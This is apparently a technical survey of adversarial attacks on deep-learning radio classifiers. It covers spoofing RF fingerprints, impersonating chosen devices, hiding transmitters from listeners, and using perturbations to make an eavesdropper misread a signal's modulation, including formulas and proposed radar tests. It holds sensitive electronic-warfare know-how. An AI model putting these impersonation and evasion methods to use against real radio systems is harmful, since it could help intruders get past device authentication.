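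The recordings were also unusually clean. In *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, an earlier study of the same kind of system, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 70 dB. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −40 dB, projected gradient descent misled the GRU on 42.2% of packets when the signal-to-noise ratio was 50 dB and on 91.3% when it was 20 dB. At 20 dB, the noise was 100 times as powerful as the perturbation, but it caused few errors by itself. Tests on very clean recordings can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it would be in the field.

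Smailes and colleagues attacked a verification system for Iridium satellites. The system condenses the start of each message into a fingerprint and rejects the message if the fingerprint is too far from stored examples. The attacker only has to increase that distance until the system rejects genuine messages. In the experiment, the attacker knew the parameters of the system's neural network but couldn't match the phase of the satellite's signal. One jamming signal, optimised over many messages, still caused a 50% error rate at −30 dB. The abstract describes a real-world evaluation, but the experiment used recorded satellite messages, a cable and a device that imitates radio channels, so this is level 3 evidence.

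### When a domain shift lets an intruder in

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) examines what happens when a network trained to identify transmitters also learns features unrelated to their hardware. The researchers used six software-defined radios of the same model: four authorised transmitters, a receiver and an attacker. The network reached 99.95% accuracy in training. Two hours later, with the transmitters in different places, it mistook device 4 for device 3 in 98.71% of cases, so the domain shift had produced one consistent confusion rather than scattered errors.

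An intruder can benefit from this consistency without computing a perturbation. When the attacker's radio sent the same repeated frame used in training, the network attributed 98.06% of the signals to device 4. When the attacker sent frames with random content, the network attributed at most 48.03% to any one device. The network had evidently learned the content of the frame as well as the hardware.

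Rejecting uncertain answers hardly helped. With a confidence threshold of 95%, the network rejected about 21% of one kind of frame and 5% of the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which rate applies to which kind, but either way, most of the intruder's signals got through.

The study also reports a 95.96% success rate for replaying recorded signals, but this figure is hard to interpret. The stated aim was to pass as any authorised device. Without a threshold, the network could only name authorised devices, so every signal should have counted as a success. The researchers also tested the network on the recordings from the attacker's receiver. They don't describe retransmitting them, which would have added the errors of the attacker's own transmitter.

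The experiment with the attacker's own signals used only one attacking radio, which may happen to resemble device 4. The researchers also scaled each device's data using that device's own statistics, which a real receiver couldn't do before identifying the sender. A better test would use many attacking radios and apply the same scaling to every radio. This would also provide a control for impersonation attacks, because an elaborate forgery should do better than an unmodified radio.

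### Copying a chosen device

The simplest way to impersonate a device is to record its signal and send it again. According to Smailes and colleagues, one experiment reproduced fingerprints this way with an expensive signal generator, but another using cheaper software-defined radios had limited success because the radios added their own errors. In their own spoofing attack, a neural network altered the replayed message and partly cancelled the fingerprint of the attacker's transmitter.

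Unlike a replay, the attack in *Replicating the Signature* can send a new message. The researchers used 31 Bluetooth boards of the same model. They trained a network to estimate eight of a device's errors, including frequency offset and I/Q imbalance, from a captured signal. A fixed formula then rebuilds the signal from these eight numbers and the packet's bits. Training the network to make the rebuilt signal match the captured one doesn't require measuring the true errors, so the researchers call the method unsupervised. After training, the method can combine the target's estimated errors with a message the attacker chooses. A second version also adjusts the resulting signal against a surrogate classifier.

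*Replicating the Signature* criticises earlier work, including the LoRa study, for reporting how often an attack fools the classifier without checking whether the receiver can still decode the packet. To illustrate the problem, the researchers used projected gradient descent to make signals pass as those of one chosen device among 12. With full access to the classifier and a strong perturbation, the attack succeeded about 63% of the time, but the bit error rate was 14.63%.

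If the errors are independent, a packet of 100 bits would arrive intact about once in seven million attempts. The Bluetooth mode in this test has no error correction, so the receiver would discard nearly every packet. An attacker trying to pass as an authorised device would therefore almost never get a message through. Destroying packets can still serve an attacker who wants to jam someone else's link. The LoRa study couldn't have measured a bit error rate for its perturbations, because they existed only in the spectrogram.

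When the researchers fed the forged signals directly into the classifier, it mistook them for the chosen device, one of 12, more than 97% of the time with both versions of the new attack. This held whether the attacker had access to the classifier, only to the victim's receiver, or to neither. The researchers also tested a method from *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and Peng, 2025), in which an accomplice's receiver tells the attacker how close the forgery is. That method worked well only with full access. Xu and colleagues had reported success rates above 95%, but according to *Replicating the Signature*, they had tested it only in simulation.

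With all 31 devices, the new attack's success rate fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, compared with 3.2% for random guessing. When there are more devices, more of them have similar errors, so the classifier more often mistakes the forgery for another device.

The researchers then transmitted the forged signals, first through a cable and then over the air from 1.5 m, from 1.5 m with a metal sheet in the way, and from 7 m. Success fell as the signal became weaker. Correcting for the attacking transmitter's own errors, mainly a frequency offset of about 870 Hz, raised success by up to 20% and brought it close to the level achieved without transmission.

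This is level 4 evidence, and stronger than most work on fingerprinting. But the researchers don't report bit error rates for the transmitted signals, a check they found missing from other work. Their classifier also had to choose one of the known devices, while a verification system might have rejected an imperfect copy. Classifiers that used the rate at which the signal's phase changes as input were the hardest to fool, and they were best at recognising genuine devices when the location or radio channel changed.

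### Hiding from a listener

People who don't want a listener to track them can conceal their transmitter's fingerprint. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) describes a Wi-Fi transmitter that rotates the phase of each symbol in a pattern derived from a secret key. A partner with the key can undo the rotation and recover the fingerprint. *HidePrint* (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2024) adds controlled noise instead, and can also reveal the fingerprint only to chosen receivers. Neither method depends on a perturbation designed for a particular classifier.

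An adversarial perturbation has to fool the listener's classifier, which the transmitter usually can't inspect. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) studied how a listener could resist such perturbations, using recorded signals from 30 Wi-Fi devices, five of them trusted. The listener had to tell trusted devices from untrusted ones, not identify each one. The transmitter designed its perturbation using the friendly receiver's classifier and relied on it to mislead the listener's classifier too.

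Yuan and Sahay gave the listener's network a spectrogram instead of I/Q samples. Perturbations limited in total power mostly changed the highest frequencies, while those with a limit on each value mostly changed the lowest. The network relied mainly on the frequencies in between, so the perturbations affected it less.

The listener's accuracy was about 88% without an attack. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 20% when the listener used I/Q samples. When the listener used spectrograms, the attack reduced accuracy to 60% if the listener's network had the same design as the friendly receiver's, and to about 80% if it didn't.

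The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because the paper's precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the test signals belonged to one of the two groups. A listener that always named that group would score about 75%. The spectrogram clearly blocked much of the perturbation's effect, but a score of 80% doesn't show that the listener could still recognise devices reliably. Precision and recall under attack would show whether it could, but the paper gives them only for clean signals.

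The listener's advantage also depends on keeping its use of the spectrogram secret. When the transmitter knew about the spectrogram and designed its perturbation for it, the listener's accuracy dropped again. Anyone claiming that a fingerprint is hidden, or that a listener can uncover it, should therefore state what each side knows about the other.

Yuan and Sahay added all the perturbations in software. They argue that the perturbation doesn't change the bit error rate because it affects only the preamble. But a Wi-Fi receiver uses the preamble to estimate the channel, and a poor estimate can cause errors in the message. Transmitting the altered packets and counting bit errors would show whether the rate changes.

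### What carries over to radars

A radar transmitter also has an oscillator, filters and an amplifier that leave errors in its signal, and the listener's receiver adds errors of its own, so radar fingerprinting can fail in the same way when the receiver or the day changes. Before attempting an attack, a tester should check whether the classifier consistently mistakes one radar for another under new conditions.

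The timing results don't carry over as easily to radar, because a LoRa preamble lasts about 8 ms but a radar pulse may last only 10 or 50 microseconds. An attacker with a separate transmitter would have to predict the next pulse from earlier ones. A radar that alters its own pulses doesn't have this problem.

The impersonation method would also need changes for radar. None of its eight numbers describes amplifier distortion, which matters little for Bluetooth signals because their amplitude is nearly constant. A radar pulse switches on and off, often through a powerful amplifier, so a convincing copy might have to reproduce both the distortion and the shape of the pulse's edges.

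Some radar recognition uses pulse timing instead of these errors. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) distinguishes ten emitters by the intervals between their pulses. A programmable radar could change these intervals without changing its hardware fingerprint, so fooling such a classifier is a different task from fooling one that relies on the fingerprint.

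That study created its own data because real radar emitters are confidential. Xing and colleagues simulated their jamming signals for a similar reason. *BladeSEI* (November 2026) provides recorded radar pulses that anyone can use. Twelve software-defined radios transmitted two waveforms across an anechoic chamber, and four receiver channels with different combinations of antenna and amplifier recorded the pulses simultaneously. The researchers repeated the recordings the next day, and again after heating the transmitters on a hot plate at 70 °C. Each four-second recording contains about 4,000 pulses per channel.

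The best of the example classifiers had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.98 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on the unmodulated pulse and 0.57 on the frequency sweep, and at 0 dB its performance was close to guessing. These scores come from one receiver channel and one session, with pulses divided at random between training and testing. The researchers also used the test pulses to decide when to stop training, which may have raised the scores. They left recognition across days, channels and temperatures to future work.

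The 12 transmitters came from a single batch, which makes them harder to tell apart, but the researchers set the filters narrower than the frequency sweep to emphasise the differences between units. The transmitters aren't operational radars, and a deployed radar with better hardware could have a much fainter fingerprint.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published adversarial test on signals from individual, operational radars. *BladeSEI* doesn't include any attacks, and *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* concerns types of waveform, not individual transmitters.

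For a first experiment, testers could use *BladeSEI* to train the target classifier on one receiver channel and the surrogate on another, since a real attacker would have a different receiver. They would first measure clean accuracy on the second day and with the heated transmitters, then add the perturbation to the I/Q samples before any scaling. The result would still be level 1 evidence, but it would separate errors caused by the attack from those caused by the receiver, the day or the temperature.

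## Modulation recognition under outside interference

An eavesdropper, or a jammer that reacts to particular signals, often identifies a signal's modulation first and records or jams only if it finds the scheme it is looking for. A separate transmitter can add interference that makes the eavesdropper's or jammer's classifier name the wrong scheme. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a drone swarm in which one drone carries the equipment to protect the rest. Unlike a radio that disguises its own modulation, the separate transmitter has to cope with unknown signal, timing and phase.

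### The RadioML datasets

The main studies of this attack all use RadioML, a family of mostly simulated signals. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes the two versions in common use:

| | RadioML 2016.10A | RadioML 2018.01A |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 220,000 | More than 2.5 million |
| Modulations | 11 | 24 |
| I/Q samples per signal | 128 | 1,024 |
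| Signal-to-noise ratio | −20 to 18 dB | −20 to 30 dB |

According to *HFEMCNet* (2026), the 2016 signals come from GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit. The digital signals carry Shakespeare text and the analogue signals carry audio, both with simulated noise, echoes and fading. The 2018 version also includes signals recorded over the air.

The noise is stronger than the signal at half of the noise levels in the 2016 set, so average accuracy over the whole set is low even without an attack. *Intelligent Radio Signal Processing* (2020) points out that researchers also pick different subsets of the modulations, which makes their results hard to compare. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (2022) reports that a larger network scored about the same as a smaller one on the 2018 set, and attributes this to the limited complexity of the signals. Neither set records the transmitted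 bits, so researchers cannot use them to measure a bit error rate.

DeepSig, which distributes the datasets, now offers them for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers make new ones from real data. Papers from July and September 2026 still use them. The shared data also make the attacker's task easier in attack tests, because the surrogate and target models learn from the same simulated channels.

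### From a known signal to an unknown one

Sadeghi and Larsson began in 2018 with an attacker who knows the network, the exact signal and its timing. For each wrong label c, their algorithm moves the signal x in the direction that most reduces the loss for that label:

δ_c = −ε_c · ∇ₓL(θ, x, c) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, c)‖

For each label c, the attack uses a binary search to find the smallest perturbation size ε_c that changes the classifier's answer, then uses the label that needs the least power. When the perturbation was about as strong as the background noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three noise levels tested.

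They then removed the three assumptions by using a universal perturbation, made on a surrogate model and shifted randomly in time. This attack needed a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB to halve accuracy, which makes the perturbation as strong as the noise when the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. The attack is therefore much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the signal.

A principal component defines a line, but the algorithm doesn't specify which of the line's two directions to use. One direction may raise the loss on most signals while the other lowers it, so anyone repeating the method should try both. In the field, a 180-degree phase shift would swap the two directions. Sadeghi and Larsson tested random timing but not random phase.

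### The attacker's own channel

Their simulation also delivered the perturbation to the receiver undistorted. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, gave the attacker a channel H that changes the strength and phase of each sample. For a fixed transmitted power P, their most effective design was

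δ = √P · H*∇ₓL / ‖H*∇ₓL‖

where H* reverses the channel's phase shifts but keeps its strengths. The attacker thereby corrects the phase and puts most of the power into samples that the channel passes well.

Suppose an input has two samples that affect the loss equally, and the channel passes the first at full amplitude and the second at a tenth. With a transmitted power of 1, three designs give:

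| Design | Transmitted amplitudes | Received amplitudes | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo the channel completely | 0.10 and 1.00 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Use the formula | 1.00 and 0.10 | 1.00 and 0.01 | 1.00 |

An attack that undoes the channel arrives with the intended shape but wastes almost all its power on the weak sample. Kim and colleagues also found this design less effective than the one in the formula. If the channel also reverses the phase of the first sample, the attack that ignores the channel lowers the loss by 0.64, which helps the classifier. The other two designs correct the phase, so they remain as effective as before.

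In the simulations, the attacker gained more from knowing the channel than from knowing the signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 recorded signals and the exact channel did more damage than attacks built with only the channel's statistics, including one in which the attacker knew the signal. An attacker with only the statistics simulates many possible channels, computes a perturbation for each, and takes the first principal component of the results. In a longer version of the study, Kim and colleagues also designed one perturbation for several receivers' channels together, because a perturbation made for one channel had little effect at another receiver.

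The simulation may exaggerate how much an attacker loses by ignoring the channel. It gives each of the 128 samples its own random strength, but at 10 million samples a second the whole input lasts only 13 microseconds. A real channel barely changes in that time, although its echoes do mix neighbouring samples. The simulation also makes the attack too easy by assuming that the perturbation arrives in step with the signal.

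### Random phase and changing perturbations

Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, dropped the assumption that the attacker controls the phase. They also replaced the single universal perturbation with a neural network G that turns a random number z into a new perturbation each time. In simplified form, training maximises

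E_{z,φ} [ L( θ, x + e^(jφ) · G(z), y ) ]

over many signals x, with a limit on the power of G(z). The factor e^(jφ) rotates the perturbation by a random phase φ, so this is a form of expectation over transformation.

The generator did no better than a single universal perturbation against an undefended modulation classifier, but it did better when the defender tried to subtract the interference. A receiver that knows what a friendly radio is sending can estimate a fixed perturbation by subtracting the known signal and averaging what remains over many transmissions. With 10,000 such transmissions, the defender restored accuracy to 67% under the single perturbation, close to the 69% measured without an attack. Accuracy was 23% under the generator's perturbations.

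The two figures come from different defences. Against the generator, the defender trained a similar generator and subtracted one of its outputs, which generally differed from the perturbation the attacker sent. Bahramali and colleagues found that this subtraction made the classifier worse, so the defence itself caused some of the fall to 23%.

Averaging also fails if the phase changes randomly between transmissions, because the rotated copies cancel. And an eavesdropper doesn't know what its target will send. The subtraction defence therefore suits a friendly radio link much better than a listener trying to recognise an opponent's modulation.

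### The software-radio experiment of 2022

Sandler and colleagues tested the perturbation over the air rather than in simulation. They transmitted with an Ettus X300 software-defined radio and received with an Ettus N200, at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. The radios were 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 m) apart with a direct line of sight, and one more test at 16 feet had no direct line of sight. A cable connected the radios' clocks, which prevented any difference in frequency.

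The classifier, a deep convolutional network trained on the 2018 version of RadioML, was right 82.5% of the time when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeded 10 dB. RadioML lacks the transmitted bits, so the researchers also generated their own signals with known messages. A second network recognised the modulations of these signals more than 99% of the time.

One attack used universal perturbations built from randomly chosen signals, with the phase rotated at random before each step. Without the rotation, the attack didn't work reliably over a real channel. Using a separate universal perturbation for each modulation was more effective. This second method suits an attacker who is protecting friendly radios and knows which modulation they use.

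**Distance.** Moving from simulation to a transmission over 4 feet lowered accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on attacked ones. The researchers attributed this to training the network only on simulated signals. Increasing the distance to 16 feet weakened the received signal by 11.8 dB, about what theory predicts for four times the distance, but changed accuracy by less than 1% on both clean and attacked signals.

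In this part of the experiment, one radio sent the signal and the perturbation together, so their ratio stayed constant. The perturbation still worked over a short indoor channel, but this setup did not test what happens when a separate interferer moves away.

As controls, the researchers also transmitted Gaussian noise and randomly shuffled copies of the perturbations at the same power. Neither lowered accuracy much, but the designed perturbations did. Gazit and colleagues transmitted no such controls in their drone-detector test.

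**Bit errors.** The decoding test used a perturbation 14 dB below the signal. Averaged over the modulations, it raised the bit error rate by less than 1% (apparently percentage points) compared with Gaussian noise of equal power. The simple receiver found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with the transmitted one, which a real receiver couldn't do for an unknown message. An average can also hide a large effect on one modulation. For a link that normally gets one bit in 10,000 wrong, an increase of half a percentage point would make errors about 50 times as frequent.

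In the final test, a separate transmitter, the X300, broadcast only the perturbation. Because the researchers had only two radios, the N200 both transmitted the RadioML signals and received the mixture, using separate antennas. Random delays kept the perturbation unsynchronized with the signal. The attack was only moderately less effective.

This is level 4 evidence for an attacker who doesn't know the timing. But if the clock cable stayed in place for this test, as the description of the equipment suggests, it helped the attacker match the signal's frequency. Without the cable, a difference of one part in a million between the radios' oscillators would be 5 kHz at this carrier frequency. That would turn the perturbation through about half a cycle relative to the signal over the 1,024 samples of one input. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate weakened the attack by Flowers and colleagues.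 Here, that error would be 10 kHz, or two parts in a million of the carrier frequency.

### Do attacks transfer between networks?

The early studies all report that a perturbation made on a surrogate model works well against the real classifier. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) concluded that attacks do not transfer directly between network types, or between networks that take I/Q samples and networks that take the samples' Fourier transform. They used this finding to build a defence from several different networks.

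| Study | Perturbation | Surrogate and target | Modulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Universal | Fully connected against convolutional | 11 | About as effective as the white-box attack |
| Kim and colleagues | Universal | Same structure, trained differently | 11 | Similar to attacking the known network |
| Bahramali and colleagues | Universal, from a generator | Fully connected against convolutional | 11 | Slightly less effective than white-box |
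| Sahay and colleagues | New for each signal | Four structures, two kinds of input | 4 | Less effective than on the surrogate |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as transfer. Sahay and colleagues emphasise that the target was more accurate than the surrogate under the same attack. An attack can meet that description and still do serious harm, as their results on four modulations from the 2018 dataset show. The perturbation was about 13 dB below the signal, and every network was at least 98.5% accurate without it:

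| Network | Attack made on the I/Q version: accuracy of I/Q / Fourier version | Attack made on the Fourier version: accuracy of Fourier / I/Q version |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 66% / 81% | 53% / 80% |
| Convolutional | 86% / 92% | 60% / 64% |
| Recurrent | 64% / 90% | 71% / 78% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 37% / 53% | 58% / 91% |

(The I/Q attacks took a single step and the Fourier attacks took several, so the two columns aren't comparable with each other.)

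The convolutional network that read I/Q samples fell to 64% accuracy under an attack designed for its Fourier version, almost as far as the Fourier version fell. Transfer in the opposite direction largely failed on the 2016 signals, where an attack that cut the I/Q version to 39% left the Fourier version at 90%.

The structure of the surrogate explains some of the difference between the studies. Kim and colleagues gave the attacker the target's own structure, which makes transfer easier. In one of Sahay's tests, accuracy fell to 22% for the surrogate and 26% for an ordinary ensemble whose members all shared one structure. But structure can't explain all of the difference, because Sadeghi and Larsson's attack transferred even though their surrogate differed from their target.

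The type of perturbation probably matters more. A universal perturbation has to work on many signals, so it's more likely to exploit something that different networks have in common. A perturbation computed for one signal can exploit a peculiarity in how one network classifies inputs close to that signal.

Sahay's classifier also had an easier task. It had to separate four modulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB, while Kim's and Bahramali's had to separate 11 at 10 dB. A perturbation as strong as the noise is therefore 18 dB below the signal in Sahay's tests but only 10 dB below it in the other two, where it has six times as much power relative to the signal. Plots of accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio don't show this difference.

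No published comparison among these studies distinguishes between the explanations. To do so, a tester would compute both types of perturbation on the same surrogates, apply them to the same targets with all 11 modulations, and keep the perturbation-to-signal ratio fixed.

Results on universal perturbations are more relevant to outside interference. A separate transmitter seldom knows the signal in advance, so it can't use a perturbation computed for that specific signal, the kind that transferred poorly in Sahay's tests. Changing the classifier's input to a Fourier transform also offers limited protection. The transform is exactly reversible, so an attacker can optimise one perturbation against both surrogates that take the original signal and surrogates that take its transform.

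### Experiments since 2022

A brief search in early December 2026 found no newer over-the-air test of this attack with longer ranges, other receivers or more realistic power levels. The closest published work concerns other tasks, such as the 2025 drone-detector test, which used distances hardly greater than those of 2022. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) targets modulation classifiers, but a backdoor attack requires tampering with the training data so that a chosen trigger later causes the error.

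In *Intelligent Disruption*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate attacks in more detail, modelling several attackers, each with several antennas, and channels that change as the receivers move. Their target is a radio link whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks, and they assume that everyone is synchronised. They observe that existing work on such links has mostly neglected the channel from the attacker to the receiver, a problem Kim and colleagues raised in 2020.

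### Does the designed signal beat ordinary jamming?

At equal power and with no further distortion, an adversarial perturbation harms modulation recognition more than Gaussian noise does. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation did far more damage than the noise in simulation, and Sandler and colleagues' did so over the air when the same radio sent both the perturbation and the signal. This advantage can disappear, as it did when Sandler and colleagues simulated strong channel noise.

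The researchers compared sending the perturbation from a separate transmitter with sending it from the signal's own radio. They don't report sending noise or a shuffled copy of the perturbation from the separate transmitter, so the test doesn't show how the designed perturbation compares with either. A tester could make that comparison with three radios on independent clocks, one each for the signal, the interference and the classifier. The interfering radio would send the designed perturbation, Gaussian noise and a shuffled copy in turn, from the same place.

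The tester should match the power of the adversarial signal and its shuffled copy at the classifier's input, after the receiver's filter. Shuffling spreads a signal over a wider band, so the filter may remove much of the shuffled copy and make the control too weak. Transmitting an ordinary modulated signal at the same power is another useful control, because a classifier trained on one signal at a time may fail whenever it receives two.

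A tester can measure the benefit of the design by raising the noise power until the noise causes as many errors as the designed signal. The difference in power between the two was 8 dB in the simulations by Flowers and colleagues. If the purpose is to protect friendly radios, the tester also has to count their bit errors at both power levels, because the stronger noise could mislead the eavesdropper but also cut off the friendly receiver.

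## Transmitters that disguise their own modulation

A radio can also disguise the modulation of its own signal. The sender wants a friendly receiver to decode the message but an eavesdropper's classifier to misidentify the modulation. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) describes a military example, in which units add small perturbations to their wartime radio traffic so that opposing forces can't identify its modulation.

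Adding a perturbation at the transmitter is physically easier than interfering from outside, because the sender knows the signal in advance and can compute a new perturbation for each stretch of it. The signal and perturbation also arrive aligned. The sender still doesn't know when the eavesdropper's classifier starts processing the signal or how noisy the eavesdropper's copy is.

The perturbation also interferes with the friendly receiver. A stronger perturbation causes more bit errors and leaves less of the transmitter's power for the message.

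### Two aims in one objective

Hameed, György and Gündüz put both aims into one formula in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019). Slightly simplified, the sender solves

maximise E[ L(θ, x + δ + z₂, y) − λ · e(x + δ + z₁, w) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the eavesdropper's loss for the true modulation y, and e is the friendly receiver's bit error rate for the message bits w. The sender can't know the noise at the friendly receiver (z₁) or at the eavesdropper (z₂), so E averages over many random examples of both. A larger λ gives more weight to bit errors.

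The bit error rate has no useful gradient, because a small change to the signal usually flips no bits. Hameed and colleagues estimated a gradient by nudging the signal in random directions and counting the errors. In another version, they removed the part of each step that would change the bit error rate, so they didn't need to choose λ.

They simulated eight modulations and an eavesdropper with a convolutional network. The perturbation had 7% of the signal's power (−11.5 dB). At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, a basic version without the bit-error term had these effects:

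| Modulation | Accuracy without disguise | Accuracy with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 2% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 10% |
| 16QAM | 48% | 38% |
| 64QAM | 53% | 38% |

Random noise of the same power hardly helped the sender. Including the bit-error term greatly reduced bit errors at high signal-to-noise ratios, although 64QAM still had far more than normal. The sender fooled the eavesdropper about as often as without the term.

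The eavesdropper can respond by training its network better. Hameed and colleagues trained the network on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. It then recognised more than 60% of signals, even under an idealised disguise computed with knowledge of the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver.

### The cost in power

In an early estimate from 2019, Flowers and colleagues found that a sender disguising BPSK with a perturbation 8 dB below the signal needed about 2 dB more transmit power, or about 58% more, to restore the original bit error rate. The signal-to-noise ratio in their simulation appears to count only the signal, so including the perturbation's own power, another 16% of the signal's, would bring the total increase to about 84%. The disguise fooled an eavesdropper with a clear signal almost every time, but one with a signal-to-noise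 ratio of 10 dB still recognised BPSK 20% of the time.

QPSK needed about 4 dB more power, or 2.5 times as much, to keep the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%. With 8PSK and 16QAM, perturbations of −8 dB or stronger caused bit errors even without noise, so extra power alone can't remove the errors. With a −4 dB perturbation, about 16% of 16QAM bits were wrong.

The spacing of the symbols explains most of this. A receiver decodes each symbol as the nearest permitted point, and denser modulations put these points closer together. For signals of equal average power:

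| Modulation | Bits per symbol | Shortest push that causes an error, relative to signal amplitude | Equivalent perturbation-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1.00 | 0 dB |
| QPSK | 2 | 0.71 | −3 dB |
| 8PSK | 3 | 0.38 | −8 dB |
| 16QAM | 4 | 0.32 | −10 dB |
| 64QAM | 6 | 0.15 | −16 dB |

A perturbation at −8 dB has 40% of the signal's amplitude, enough to push an 8PSK symbol into its neighbour's region but not a QPSK symbol. Average power is only a guide, because a perturbation that concentrates its power on a few symbols can cause errors at a lower average power.

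A transmitter probably has to accept more bit errors to fool an eavesdropper whose classifier was adversarially trained. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) found in *SafeAMC* that perturbations made against such classifiers move symbols towards the nearest constellation points of other modulations. Larger movements of this kind are likely to cause bit errors as well.

### What error correction adds

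An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair some mistakes. The Hamming (7,4) code, for example, sends seven bits for every four bits of message and can correct any single error in each seven-bit block. A sender who uses it can tolerate a perturbation that causes scattered errors, as long as they rarely fall in the same block. However, the message takes 75% longer to send.

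DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a neural network to turn an ordinary signal into a disguised one in a single pass. Training minimised

α · [−log(1 − p)] + β · [b · d] + γ · [P_δ / P_x]

The first bracket decreases with p, the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation. The second multiplies b, the bit error rate after decoding, by d, the distance the disguise moves the symbols. The distance has a gradient, which the bit error rate lacks. The last bracket is the perturbation's power relative to the signal's.

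For QPSK, training with the Hamming code lowered the signal-to-noise ratio needed to keep bit errors to one in 1,000 by about 1.5 to 2 dB, compared with training without it. The eavesdropper became slightly more accurate at some noise levels. Some of the benefit came from the training itself, because coded signals sent through a network trained without the code communicated worse than those sent through a network trained with it. The researchers put the difference at about 25% but don't say what that percentage measures.

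A stronger error-correcting code can make even dense modulations usable. Hameed and colleagues first used a code in which two thirds of the transmitted bits carried the message, then one in which half did. With the second code, the disguised 64QAM signal had no bit errors in their simulation at signal-to-noise ratios of 16 dB or more, but the same message takes a third longer to send than with the first.

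### Keeping the disguise inside the band

A transmitter can keep a perturbation from causing bit errors by placing its power just outside the signal's band. The intended receiver filters that power out, while an eavesdropper who records a wider band feeds it to the classifier. But the eavesdropper can also filter it out, and unexpected power beside the band reveals that someone has altered the signal.

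In *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (2020), DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley replaced the power term in the training objective with one that compares the spectra of the signal and the perturbation. One version of this term, which limits the influence of extreme differences, kept much more of the perturbation inside the band but raised the bit error rate. Giving bit errors more weight lowered the rate again but made the eavesdropper more accurate. The researchers judged the spectra by eye and didn't test the disguise against a filter.

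Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, tested whether a perturbation still fools an eavesdropper who filters the signal. Their sender applies the filter it expects the eavesdropper to use to the gradient at every step, then keeps the perturbation only at the times when the signal matters most to the classifier. They simulated 26 modulations with a perturbation at −20 dB. Filtering cut the fooling rates of four ordinary attacks from between 92% and 98% to between 41% and 45%, but cut the rate of their attack only from 92.8% to 90.2%. Their attack's fooling rate was still at least 87.9% with other types and widths of filter.

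The sender in this test knew the eavesdropper's network. Wen and colleagues also report no bit error rates, which is a serious gap because a perturbation that passes the eavesdropper's filter will usually pass the friendly receiver's too. The points of 256QAM, one of the modulations they used, are so close together that a perturbation of −22 dB can cause an error.

If the disguising signal is constant, an eavesdropper may estimate it from the known opening of a transmission and remove it as if it were channel distortion. *Waveform Manipulation Against DNN-based Modulation Classification Attacks* (2023) therefore adds the disguising signal only to the part that carries the message.

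### A cooperative jammer for 5G

A friendly jammer can produce the perturbation instead of the sender. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make 5G Communications "Invisible"*, simulated a jammer with knowledge of the transmitted signal and the eavesdropper's classifier. The classifier detects only whether a signal is present, and the perturbation is meant to make it label the signal as noise.

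One test used a QPSK signal 3 dB above the noise. If the friendly receiver could tolerate 15% bit errors, a perturbation 8 dB below the noise hid the signal 65% of the time. Few links could work with that many errors without strong error correction. A jammer closer to the eavesdropper needed less power and disturbed the friendly receiver less. As written, the paper's equations apply the distance loss to amplitude instead of power, which would exaggerate this advantage.

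Kim and colleagues then simulated a 5G phone's transmission to a base station, including its error-correcting code. When the jammer used enough power, the designed perturbation hid the signal far more often than Gaussian noise did. They also conclude that the perturbation caused fewer bit errors than the noise.

This kind of hiding works only if the eavesdropper relies on the network. In the QPSK example, the signal and noise together have three times the power of the noise alone. Even if the perturbation opposed the signal perfectly, the total power would still be about twice that of the noise. An eavesdropper who knows the usual noise level could detect the excess with a simple power measurement.

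### Changing the symbols instead

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, argue that perturbations inevitably increase bit errors and do little against classifiers built on expert-designed features, which are statistics chosen because they differ between modulations. They propose changing the symbols themselves, so that the signal has the statistics of another modulation. The sender does not need to know anything about the eavesdropper's classifier.

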